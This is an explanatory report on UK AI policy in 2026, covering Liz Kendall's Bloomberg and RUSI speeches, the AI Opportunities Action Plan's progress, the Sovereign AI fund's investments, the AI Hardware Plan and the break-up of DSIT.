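# Liz Kendall's first AI speech as UK technology secretary, January 2026

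## The speech, the speaker and British AI policy in January 2026

On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave her first speech on artificial intelligence (AI), "Winning for Britain on AI", at the London offices of Bloomberg, the financial news and data company. In the official transcript, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026), she says AI is "now the engine of economic power and of hard power", the latter meaning a state's ability to get its way by military or economic force. She argued that Britain should aim to win the race to use the technology and leave the contest over the biggest data centres to the United States and China. She also said that some jobs would go, and announced a government unit to study AI's effect on work and a target of training 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Less than six months later she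 was out of government and her department no longer existed, though many of the policies she listed continued under other ministers.

### Kendall and her department

Kendall has been the Labour MP for Leicester West since 2010. Her official UK government biography, *The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP*, lists her as Secretary of State for Work and Pensions from 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025. She led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from then until 20 July 2026. She moved in a reshuffle that followed the resignation of the deputy prime minister, Angela Rayner, according to Computing's *Liz Kendall takes over science and technology brief*. Her predecessor at DSIT, Peter Kyle, went to run the Department for Business and Trade.

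The technology news site UKTN observed in a profile that month, *Who is new tech secretary Liz Kendall* (2025), that Kendall and Kyle both came from politics and had little direct experience of the industry. UKTN also recalled her part in a controversial tightening of eligibility for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Her fourteen months in charge of benefits and job centres probably shaped the speech more than any lack of technical training did. Most of the day's new policy was in the passages on employment, and she wanted the new unit to bring together the work of four departments, including her old one.

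Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created DSIT in February 2023. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, from BCS, the professional body for IT, says he wanted it to speed up growth and make Britain a "science and technology superpower". After Labour won the 2024 election, the new government moved two teams from the Cabinet Office into DSIT: the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services, and the Incubator for AI, which makes AI tools for the public sector. By January 2026 the department had about 3,000 people and handled science and innovation, AI policy, telecoms, online safety and the digital side of government.

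### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Kendall spoke that week because the government was marking the first anniversary of its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Kyle had commissioned the plan in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak's government organise the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Clifford made 50 recommendations, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched them as government policy on 13 January 2025.

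The plan has three parts, and the UK government's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), uses the same headings. "Lay the foundations to enable AI" covers data centres, public data, skills, regulation and compute (the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems). "Change lives by embracing AI" covers adoption in public services and private firms. "Secure our future with homegrown AI", by far the shortest section of the update, covers British AI companies, which the government backs through its Sovereign AI Unit, a team with up to £500 million to invest.

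### What Kendall argued

She began with the claim about power and the image of a race, then turned to benefits. She said the National Health Service (NHS) was using AI to halve treatment time for stroke patients, and that she had seen AI tutors help disadvantaged children in Leicester. She then argued that Britain should not rely too heavily on other countries, because semiconductors had become bargaining chips between nations and some countries were turning the AI supply chain into a weapon. She listed Britain's assets, including its universities, its data, a "pragmatic approach on regulation" and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Finally, she reviewed a year's progress on the action plan and described the help available to young companies that might otherwise leave for the United States.

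Midway through the speech, Kendall said some people had told her that Britain should be pleased to rank third in the world on AI. She answered that nobody runs their fastest race to come third. Her strategy was to compete on adoption, and she supported it with two comparisons. The first was Olympic funding. After winning a single gold medal in 1996, Britain concentrated lottery money on its best sports and finished second in the medal table in 2016. The second was the history of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which spread through the whole economy and change how most of it works. She said the countries that gained most from them were the ones that adopted them "the broadest and the deepest", whoever made the initial discovery. She therefore wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. But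 she argued that people would go along with this only if they thought the technology safe and expected help with its effects. She then turned to jobs, admitted that some would go while others replaced them, and announced her measures.

The two comparisons are in some tension, because the Olympic method works by giving less to weaker sports, while the lesson Kendall drew from history is that breadth wins. She wanted to "unashamedly back our winners" in fields such as life sciences, financial services and defence, but also wanted hospitality firms and small shops to use AI. She did not say which aim would take priority when money ran short.

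### What was new on the day

Most of the speech restated existing policy. Kendall used the words "I can today announce", or something close to them, four times.

| Subject | Before 28 January | What Kendall added |
|---|---|---|
| AI and the Future of Work Unit | No such unit | A unit inside DSIT to gather evidence on AI and jobs and coordinate departments, with an expert panel that includes the CBI (the main employers' body) and the TUC (the trade union federation) |
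| Training in AI skills | A target of 7.5 million workers by 2030 | 10 million by 2030, at least 2 million of them in small and medium-sized businesses |
| TechLocal | TechFirst, a £187 million technology skills programme | £27 million to help people, women in particular, into entry-level technology jobs |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million, with James Wise of the investment firm Balderton Capital as chair | A standalone team with "maximum autonomy" |

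Two of these were less new than they sounded. Kendall called TechLocal a new programme, but the UK government treated it as a strand of TechFirst in the progress update. The government had already committed £7.8 million to university AI courses and traineeships under the TechLocal name. Although the Sovereign AI Unit was promised autonomy, DSIT would still be its delivery body when its next phase opened in April.

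Nearly everything else in the speech predated it. The government had switched on its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025. The tax changes for start-ups and the expansion of BridgeAI, which helps businesses adopt AI, came from the autumn 2025 Budget. The AI Growth Lab, a proposed regulatory sandbox in which firms from several sectors could test products under relaxed rules, was still at the call-for-evidence stage. It is less clear whether the G7 ambition was new. MLex's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026), a same-day summary from a regulatory news service, described it as a new goal, though Kendall did not present it as an announcement.

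### Three quarters delivered?

Kendall told her audience that the government had made huge strides in twelve months, "delivering three quarters of the actions we promised". She did not give the underlying count. The government published it the next day, 29 January, in the progress update, which listed 38 of 50 actions, or 76 per cent, as delivered.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear what the 38 actions represent, because ministers described them in three ways. They said in the speech that they had "delivered" the actions, in Kendall's foreword to the update that they had "met" them, and in the update's introduction that they had "met our commitments against" them. The last is the weakest claim and probably the most exact, since a government can meet a commitment to launch or designate something long before anyone benefits from it. In the update, ministers did not define "met"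 or list the twelve open actions, but they referred readers to an online UK government dashboard for the progress of each action. Ministers were also assessing their own progress, and a simple count gives a set of guidelines the same weight as a supercomputer.

The achievements the UK government described were at very different stages. Some were done: Isambard-AI was running, AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays (2.4 million scans), and the AI Security Institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff. Others had hardly started. The promised twentyfold expansion of public compute is due by 2030. Ministers expected to put out tenders for AI tutoring tools by March 2026, and hoped to have an AI tool for planning decisions in regional trials by May and ready for the whole country in 2027. They also still had to bring AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps AI data centres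 with planning and power, "from designation to delivery". The update does not tie these projects to individual ticks, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 38 were finished and how many had only made a good start. The "three quarters" figure is therefore a reasonable measure of activity but gives almost no information about results.

Progress was weakest on regulation. On the day of the speech, MLex said it was unclear whether the government counted any of the requirements on regulators, such as building up their expertise, as complete. Lawyers at Lewis Silkin later graded the results "a solid C", or perhaps a B minus, and judged that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Work with regulators on sandboxes was continuing, but the lawyers saw none on reforming the law on text and data mining, the bulk copying of material for computers to analyse. The plan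 had called for rules at least as competitive as the EU's. The lawyers partly excused the government on this point because the EU's own approach was changing, which made it a poor target.

Stronger AI legislation was not among the 50 commitments, so the government lost no marks for not introducing it. Lewis Silkin suspected a "Washington effect", in which US signals of caution about regulation had made other governments less willing to adopt binding rules.

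### The transcript and the press

The official transcript of Kendall's speech is incomplete. In two places, the words "[political content removed]" replace part of what she said. This is routine, since civil servants may not use government channels for party purposes and cut such passages from ministers' speeches before publishing them. The first cut is in the opening, just before Kendall says that the government's mission is to help people through the changes AI brings. The second follows her line that "whilst change is inevitable, the consequences are not", and comes just before she promises to support people through the jobs transition. Given where the cuts fall, she was presumably contrasting Labour with its opponents on how governments treat workers in an industrial upheaval. If so, her argument about jobs is less partisan in the published version than in the speech her audience heard.

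The speech also contains slips. Kendall dated the government's Modern Industrial Strategy to November 2025, but ministers had launched it in June. She counted four AI Growth Zones, but the progress update published a day later listed five.

Newspapers and broadcasters mostly focused on the free courses. DSIT had announced the wider training programme the same day, and Coast FM's copy of a Sky News story, *UK rolls out free AI training, but will it save your job?* (2026), was online at 02:45, before Kendall spoke. It quotes her as saying that making AI work for Britain "means Britons who can work with AI". That line is not in the transcript and must have come from material reporters had in advance. The BBC also led with the training. Its story, which Capital FM reprinted as *Govt offers UK adults free AI training for work*, included a warning from the Institute for Public Policy Research,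 a think tank, that workers would need to know more than "just how to prompt a chatbot".

bne IntelliNews' *UK government launches free AI training to upskill 10mn workers by 2030* (2026) took the same angle and added that Starmer was about to leave for China that day. The magazine Business Matters, in an extract on the news aggregator Briefly's *Liz Kendall unveils AI 'Future of Work' unit*, put the new unit first and the 10 million target second, and MLex led on the action plan. Hard power, the idea with which Kendall had opened, made none of these headlines.

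### From January to December 2026

In June the Treasury and DSIT launched the AI Economics Institute, a joint research body. It absorbed the Future of Work Unit, which Kendall had announced less than five months earlier.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Kendall, Kyle and the science minister, Lord Vallance, among those who "have left government". In Young (2026), *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*, a Business Matters report from that afternoon, Kendall defends her record in the language of the January speech, saying that Britain needs "greater leverage and sovereign control" over AI. Young credited her tenure with three main results: the launch of Sovereign AI (as the investment unit had come to be known), a £1.1 billion plan for AI chips and a ban on social media for under-16s.

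Her department was abolished the same day. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported that Downing Street had confirmed the end of a stand-alone science ministry. Two days later the government set out the details in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds. Its official short form is BIST, although the first version of the fact sheet used DBIST and some coverage continued to do so. DSIT's work was split between three places.

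| Responsibility | Home after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, the AI Security Institute, the AI Economics Institute (with the Treasury) | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation, AI policy, AI Growth Zones, public compute for researchers, Sovereign AI, AI adoption across the economy | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Telecoms, online safety, the Government Digital Service with its Incubator for AI | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

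Kanishka Narayan, who had been a junior minister under Kendall, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence. He has a post in both the Cabinet Office and BIST and the right to attend cabinet. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists most of the programmes from the Bloomberg speech as his responsibilities, split between the two departments. Accounts differ on who runs the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. PCR's *Narayan appointed UK’s first Minister for AI* (2026) named Lord Vallance as its chair, although he had just left the government. The employment minister Andrew Western later told Parliament that the Minister for AI leads it. These accounts could both be true if Vallance chairs the meetings and Narayan is responsible for the policy.

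The government argued for the break-up on the grounds that technology is not a separate sector and belongs inside the departments where it can do most for growth. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, thought it a mistake. Her *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* concedes that DSIT struggled for influence at first, but argues that it had just got through the disruption of being set up and that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The new minister answers to two departments, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also expected little from moving AI to the centre, since the Digital Service had found it hard to change government when it was first based in the Cabinet Office.

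Early signs supported her view, at least on disruption. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that two weeks after the announcement, ministers had still not published their portfolios and nobody could say where many DSIT civil servants would go. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked three departments for an explanation in a letter of 3 August (*Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026). Five months of evidence is too little to show whether the new arrangement works worse than the old one in the long run.

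By the autumn the new team was giving its own speeches. On 12 October Narayan gave *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) at Imperial College London. On 16 November Western confirmed, in reply to a question from the Labour MP Catherine Fookes, that the target of 10 million workers still stood (Fookes and Western, 2026, *Employment*).

Kendall, by now a backbencher, was less satisfied. In *Prepare or decline* (2026), an essay of 30 November, she wrote that Britain would win on AI only if the government made it a top priority, and that "this has not been the case so far". She did not exempt her own ten months in charge from that criticism. She welcomed the appointment of an AI minister who attends cabinet, but thought Narayan could not lead the change alone, especially with "no longer a dedicated department to help drive this work". She asked for a named AI minister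 in every department.

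## AI as economic and hard power, and state backing for British AI firms

Kendall called AI the engine of economic and hard power, but the evidence she gave in January, on semiconductors and supply chains, was mostly about dependence on other countries. She named defence, financial services and healthcare as areas where complete dependence would be especially risky. She also wanted homegrown AI for reasons unrelated to geopolitics. She thought more competition in AI would be good for everyone, and that the public would accept the technology more readily if the benefits went beyond "a wealthy and unaccountable few".

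All this supports the conclusion that a country that buys its chips and models abroad is vulnerable, because it can lose access to them or be threatened with that loss in a negotiation about something else. This does not show that AI gives a state military strength. In January Kendall named defence as a sector to protect and to back, but did not explain how AI would make armed forces more powerful. Nor did she explain why a British-owned company would give the British state any control over the technology, which is not obvious if the company's investors, customers and chips are mostly foreign.

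The largest gap is in her own strategy. She wanted Britain to win by using AI faster than its rivals, but the most capable public models come from American companies, so fast adoption alone would deepen the dependence she was warning about. State backing for British AI firms was in effect her answer, though she did not present it that way.

### The RUSI speech and AI sovereignty

Kendall filled some of these gaps on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), she repeated the line about economic and hard power, after arguing that the nations that pull ahead are those that master the "defining currency" of their age, which used to be navies, railways and power grids and is now AI. She said countries that harness AI will cure diseases and create trillion-dollar companies, but also build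 "far more powerful militaries". As signs that the great powers already think this way, she cited American spending on drones and autonomous warfare and Chinese spending on semiconductors. This spending is evidence of what governments believe about AI, which is weaker than evidence that they are right, but their beliefs may matter nearly as much to a country exposed to its rivals' choices.

She also gave a new figure, saying that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. She did not name them, but they are presumably the largest American technology companies. The danger she described in January came from other states, but she now also saw one in a handful of firms that could set prices and terms of access without any government involved.

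Her answer was AI sovereignty, a term she had been vague about before. In December 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked her what sovereign AI capability meant, how much of it Britain had and how she would measure it. In a letter of 18 December, Kendall (2025) replied that it was about making sure the UK "has what it needs to become a global leader in AI". She then listed programmes and sums of money, but did not say how she would measure the capability.

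At RUSI she defined sovereignty more precisely. She said some countries want to build the whole AI "stack" themselves, from energy and chips to models and applications, while others want institutions and rules that fit their national culture. For Britain, she said, sovereignty meant reducing over-dependence and increasing resilience in areas of strategic importance. She explicitly rejected isolation and said Britain would continue to use the best technology and welcome foreign investment.

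Kendall wanted leverage, which she thought Britain would have if it became "an indispensable partner" in the world's AI supply chain. DSIT's press release, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), described this as concentrating on a few things Britain does better than anyone, "so crucial that we can never be cut out". The Dutch company ASML is the clearest existing example. It is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so every leading chipmaker depends on it. Having such a company gives a smaller country influence, but it also gives larger countries a reason to pressure it. The Netherlands restricted ASML's exports to China under heavy American pressure.

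Kendall also wanted to gain leverage by working with "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China that have real technological strengths. She mentioned Germany, France, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea. She wanted them to invest jointly in parts of the AI supply chain where they share an advantage, and to pool their work on AI security. Her model was the Quantum Development Group, in which 13 countries cooperate on quantum technology. The only sum she gave for existing cooperation was £6 million for a joint quantum project with Germany.

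Kendall was careful to say that none of this weakened the relationship with the United States, and she reaffirmed the two countries' Tech Prosperity Deal. This left a gap in her argument, since the AI firms Britain depends on are overwhelmingly American and she never treated the United States as a source of risk. She was much blunter about people who want to pause AI development, calling a pause "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. If AI is the currency of power, a country that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on. The argument has less force against a pause that the main powers agree on.

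### How the Sovereign AI Unit works

The Sovereign AI Unit is the main instrument of this policy. In the June 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury gave DSIT £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, up to £500 million of this was for the unit. Kendall's December letter lists £8 million for OpenBind, a drug discovery consortium, and £5 million for a fellowship in AI for science, both spent before the unit's formal launch.

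Kendall launched the unit as an investment fund on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of the self-driving car company Wayve. James Wise chairs it. The venture capitalist Suzanne Ashman is managing partner, and Joséphine Kant, who used to work at the American start-up accelerator Y Combinator, is head of ventures.

In January Kendall promised the unit "maximum autonomy" without defining it. She came closest to explaining it in her launch speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), where she said an investment committee would decide whom to back, free from political interference. Ministers still appointed the chair and set the budget, so the autonomy covers individual deals while the government controls the fund's purpose and size.

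A company can get several kinds of help:

- **Investment.** The fund buys shares on commercial terms, either leading a funding round or joining one. On its website, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, it gives a range of £1 million to £10 million per investment. It has five priority areas: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and the testing and assurance of AI systems.
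- **Computing time.** Start-ups can apply for up to 1 million GPU hours on public supercomputers, a GPU being the type of chip that does most AI work. That is equivalent to about 114 chips running day and night for a year.
- **People.** Firms that receive investment get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for researchers.
- **Grants and contracts.** These pay for research, new datasets and trial projects with public bodies, with awards of up to £10 million.

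The fund will also pay the legal fees of a start-up that wants to turn itself into a UK company.

A spokesperson, Michael Gaffney, described the selection process in EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). The investment team assesses a company's technical merit, commercial potential and relevance to national priorities. Companies apply for computing time through an open competition and must also show that they need it. In return, some winners give the fund a right of first refusal, which lets it invest in their next funding round before outsiders can. Kendall said at the launch that the fund had signed five such agreements. The state can therefore gain from the free computing time it provides if a company does well enough to make the option worth using.

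It is less clear how the £500 million divides. DSIT's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (2026), mentions a £282 million offer for research and development. *From strategy to spend* (2026), by lawyers at the firm CMS, describes one part of that offer, a grants programme that opened on launch day. If the £282 million comes out of the £500 million, only £218 million is left for buying shares. Kendall, however, spoke as if the whole £500 million would go into companies.

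### What the fund has bought

Sovereign AI does not publish the size of its stakes, but the size of the whole funding round is often public, from Kendall's speeches, Tech.eu's funding database or government announcements. In *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced OLIX as Sovereign AI's fifth investment. It then announced investments in Fractile, in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), and Agon, in *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

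| Company | Business | Date (2026) | Whole round | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that lets different types of AI chip work together | April | €86 million | Tech.eu |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings | April | $1.1 billion | Kendall, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* |
| Isomorphic Labs | AI for drug design | May | €1.8 billion | Tech.eu |
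| OLIX | AI chips | August | Not given | Cabinet Office |
| Fractile | AI chips | November | Over £500 million | Cabinet Office |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI | November | $70 million | Cabinet Office |

Tech.eu also lists CuspAI, in a €394 million funding round, and Potential Sciences. Six more start-ups received computing time at the launch: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey.

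Callosum fits the fund's stated purpose best. Its software spreads work across chips of different designs, according to Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026). If it succeeds, customers will find it easier to use British chips alongside those of established suppliers, which could also help other companies in the portfolio.

The larger deals are less likely to give the government influence. Fractile's round valued the company at over £5 billion, so if the fund kept to its usual ceiling of £10 million, it bought at most 0.2 per cent. Fractile's other backers include CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, which also created Isomorphic Labs. Stakes this small may earn money for the Exchequer, but they would not let the government stop a sale or steer a company. Ministers can block takeovers on security grounds under the National Security and Investment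 Act 2021 without owning any shares.

### The AI Hardware Plan

At RUSI Kendall also promised a plan for AI chips, which DSIT published on 8 June. She presented it the next day at London Tech Week, an industry conference. In her speech there, she put the government's support at £1.1 billion, made up of four sums:

- £120 million to take new chip designs from idea to working prototype, including £20 million for a laboratory near Cambridge where firms can test them in realistic conditions;
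- £80 million for skills, including bursaries and more funding for PhD-level study;
- £750 million for a supercomputer that uses several types of chip;
- £150 million from the British Business Bank, the state-owned development bank, for a new fund run by the American investor Playground Global.

Over half of the supercomputer money is for inference chips, which run AI models after training. Kendall chose this part of the market because different AI tasks increasingly need different hardware, which gives specialist newcomers an opening. The government will reserve £150 million for start-ups under an "advance market commitment", a promise to buy a product once it is ready if it meets an agreed standard. A start-up can show investors that promise as proof of a first customer. The government will spend a further £250 million on the most successful new chips once they are on the market.

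This is probably the best-designed part of the programme, because it pays for performance and gives young companies a customer, which they often find harder to get than capital. But less of the money was new than the headline suggested. In December Kendall had committed up to £100 million to the same kind of purchase, so the June plan added £50 million. James Blackman's *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026), in the trade publication RCR Wireless News, places the £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. In January Kendall had listed a national supercomputer there at up to £750 million. If the two are the same machine, about two thirds of the £1.1 billion was an old pledge. Blackman also reports commitments of nearly £4 billion from the American chipmaker AMD and the cloud company Nebius, more than three times the government's total.

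Kendall based her case for the plan on a market that she expected to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. A British share of 5 per cent would bring in $50 billion, she said. The figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast. By comparison, Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, had total revenue of about $4 billion in the year to March 2025. Britain's strength is in designing chips, and firms like Arm and Fractile rely on factories abroad, chiefly in Taiwan, to make them. A successful British chip would therefore still be exposed to the supply chain that worried Kendall in January.

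### Tax changes and public contracts

Alongside direct investment, Kendall listed three tax measures from the autumn 2025 Budget, all meant to keep companies that start in Britain from leaving to grow. The government doubled the eligibility limits for Enterprise Management Incentives, which let smaller companies pay staff partly in tax-favoured share options. It doubled how much young firms can raise through schemes that give their investors tax relief. It also gave newly listed companies a three-year exemption from stamp duty reserve tax, normally a 0.5 per cent charge on buying shares. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Autumn Budget 2025 the tech takeaways* (2025), put the saving from the exemption at up to £50 million a year.

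None of these measures is specific to AI. The first two may well matter to a company of 200 people trying to keep its engineers. The stamp duty exemption looks too small and too short to decide where a company lists, because New York's main attraction is how much money investors there have to invest.

Kendall also promised to change procurement rules and "buy British wherever we can". The words "wherever we can" matter because Britain's trade agreements oblige it to open many larger contracts to foreign bidders. Lewis Silkin described plans for an online marketplace where firms could show new products to many public bodies at once. At RUSI, Kendall cited £400 million that the Ministry of Defence had set aside for British innovation.

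The new government extended the idea on 31 August with a £100 million scheme run through Sovereign AI. Its announcement, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), describes the first four competitions, which cover NHS productivity, more efficient computing, links between data and AI in defence systems, and security tests for AI agents. Winners can receive some payment up front and keep the intellectual property. These terms remove two common obstacles for small suppliers, who often lack the cash reserves or track record public buyers ask for.

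### Checking the figures for the sector

To support her optimism, Kendall said in January that in 2025 British AI start-ups had raised £6 billion, up 80 per cent on 2024, and the AI sector had grown 23 times faster than the economy.

The investment figure is sound. HSBC Innovation Banking's *2025 UK innovation review*, written with the data company Dealroom, reports that AI start-ups raised $7.9 billion (about £6 billion) in 2025, an increase of 80 per cent. Just over a third of the money, $2.7 billion, arrived in the last quarter. UKTN's *Record AI investment drives strongest UK startup funding since 2022* (2026) reports that UK start-ups of all kinds raised $17 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and that AI companies accounted for 19 of the 28 largest rounds.

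The growth multiple is harder to trace. The most likely source is a study by Perspective Economics, commissioned by DSIT. *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found that the sector's gross value added, the measure of what an industry contributes to the economy, rose by 103 per cent, from £5.8 billion in 2023 to £11.8 billion in 2024. Dividing 103 by 23 gives about 4.5 per cent, which is close to the growth of the whole economy in cash terms that year. If officials worked it out this way, the figure is for 2024, although Kendall's "last year" meant 2025. Using revenue, which rose by 68 per cent, would give a multiple of about 15.

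Another minister, Feryal Clark, had used a much bigger number. She wrote in her foreword to the study that the sector had grown 150 times faster than the economy since 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies*. That seems to compare the sector's growth in cash with the economy's growth after inflation, so it is not like for like. Both multiples also make a small industry sound more important than it is. At £11.8 billion, the AI sector was less than half of one per cent of the economy.

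### Whether the money can buy leverage

A £500 million fund is large for British start-ups but tiny by the AI industry's standards. American AI companies raised well over $100 billion from investors in 2025 on any of the usual counts, so the whole fund is worth less than three days of their fundraising. The size of the American economy explains only part of the gap. The Royal Academy of Engineering found in its *State of UK deep tech 2025 report* that Britain invests just over a third as much per head as the United States in deep tech, meaning companies built on new science or engineering.

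British technology executives made the same complaint more loudly as the year went on. In September, a group of them published an open letter asking for £20 billion, 40 times the size of the fund, and warning that Britain risked losing resilience and influence (Emma Woollacott, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, 2026). Two days before the October Budget, Saskia Koopman of City AM reported a similar warning and a call for a comprehensive strategy (*Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, 2026). The executives' arithmetic is right, although they have an obvious interest in the state investing in their industry.

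At the launch, Wise answered the criticism by saying that an investment of this size could change the course of a young company, and that the fund would introduce founders to larger investors when they needed more (Tech.eu, *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*, 2026). He is right about very young companies, for which £5 million and access to a supercomputer can decide whether a project happens. His reply is less convincing for Fractile or Ineffable Intelligence, which could raise hundreds of millions privately.

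The keystone argument is a better defence. If leverage comes from a few things that others cannot do without, Britain does not need to match American spending across the board. But somebody has to identify those things early. The fund's five priority areas cover most of the AI industry, so they show little sign of the concentration that Kendall called for at RUSI.

### Picking winners

Critics of industrial policy have long argued that governments are bad at choosing companies because officials know less than investors and find it hard to abandon a failure. Kendall's talk of backing winners left her open to this objection. The fund's design partly addresses it, since professional investors make the decisions and usually invest alongside private funds that risk their own money on the same company. Gaffney told EMEA Finance that the fund could not guarantee that every business would succeed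 but expected a return overall. Venture capital normally works this way, with a few large successes paying for many losses.

When well-known private investors are already competing to join a funding round, the government is less likely to back a weak company, but the company would probably have raised the money anyway. The fund can make the most difference to companies that private investors have overlooked, but it also has the least outside evidence that those companies are good investments. Free computing time, early public contracts and fast visas avoid some of this problem, because private investors cannot offer them.

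Kendall cited as a precedent Inmos, a semiconductor company in which James Callaghan's Labour government invested £50 million in the 1970s. She credited it with starting the chip industry around Bristol. Her critics could also cite Inmos, because the state sold it to Thorn EMI in 1984 and it passed to a Franco-Italian chipmaker five years later. It failed as a state-owned national champion, but it seems to have helped train a generation of engineers. Benefits of that kind take decades to appear, and the state has no control over who receives them.

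Some venture capitalists had the opposite worry, that the fund would be slow and bureaucratic. Wise replied that his team had met one company's founders on a Monday, done its checks on the Tuesday and made a decision on the Wednesday. That answers the charge of slowness well, but one day of checks is very little for public money, particularly when taxpayers cannot see how much the fund then paid.

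### The government's own reliance on American AI

Kendall warned about over-reliance while her department was working with American AI companies. DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Around the time of the Bloomberg speech, Anthropic was working with the government on an AI assistant for jobseekers, and Meta was funding specialists to build open-source AI tools for public services. The Meta arrangement probably creates the least dependence, since the government can run and change open-source software itself.

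Kendall's definition of sovereignty allows for such deals, because she said Britain would go on using the best technology available. The government could also move a jobseekers' assistant to another supplier without much harm to national security. The harder cases are in the areas she called strategic, and the new government created such a case in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the state is putting in. Each company's credits work only on its own models, so the laboratory may find it expensive to switch once they run out. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

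There is a practical case for taking the credits, because no British company offers a general-purpose model of the same quality, and a laboratory that refused American models would do worse work on a serious danger. But the deal shows how little bargaining power Britain has gained so far. Kendall's approach would need British suppliers that the American companies depend on in turn, and the chip start-ups that might become such suppliers have yet to prove themselves at scale.

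### Funding and status after the 2026 Budget

The fund survived the change of government and the end of DSIT. It formally belongs to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, although the Cabinet Office has taken the lead in announcing its investments since August.

John Healey, the new chancellor, gave the fund more money in his first Budget on 28 October, but official accounts of the amount differ. The Treasury announced an extra £60 million four days earlier, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported the same sum on the day. On 23 November the Cabinet Office put the increase at £140 million, which may include money from another part of the Budget. Depending on which figure is right, the fund now has up to £560 million or £640 million. Either way, the increase was a minor item in an AI package of more than £700 million, much of which went to security.

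Healey also widened the fund's remit to physical and industrial AI. The fund's investment in Agon, announced on 23 November, is its clearest move yet into hard power in the military sense. A former British Army officer co-founded Agon, which has offices in London and Berlin. Its chief executive says its purpose is to build the infrastructure and AI models to train and test autonomous defence systems "in Europe, for Europe". The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs technology with military and civilian uses, also invested in Agon, the first time it has invested alongside Sovereign AI.

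## The aim of adopting AI faster than any other G7 country

Alongside state investment in AI companies, the other part of Kendall's strategy was for British firms, public bodies and workers to adopt AI faster than those in any other G7 country. She based this goal on three premises: Britain should not settle for third place in AI, it should not try to build more data centres than the United States or China, and the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were those that adopted them most widely.

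Kendall's premise about data centres is easy to accept, because the government had set aside £1 billion to expand free public computing, while the largest American technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on their own computing. The other two premises need more support than she gave them.

### Third in the world

Kendall said the claim that Britain is third came from "some people" and named no ranking. One likely origin is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which Stanford University compiles from dozens of indicators, including research papers, private investment, hiring and legislation. Britain came third in its 2024 edition. Another is data on private investment alone. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in British AI companies at $4.5 billion in 2024, behind $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Ministers also often say that Britain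 has the world's third-largest AI market.

The claim was already out of date on the broader rankings. Stanford's next edition, published shortly before the speech, placed India third, South Korea fourth and Britain fifth. The Global AI Index from the British news company Tortoise had ranked Singapore above Britain since 2023. The countries just below the top two have similar scores, so a small change in the weights can move one of them several places.

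These rankings are also a poor measure of whether ordinary firms use AI. They are based mostly on research, investment and talent, so Britain could rise in them even if no more shops or building firms adopted the technology. Kendall used third place to dismiss complacency, but it did not show how fast Britain was adopting AI compared with the rest of the G7.

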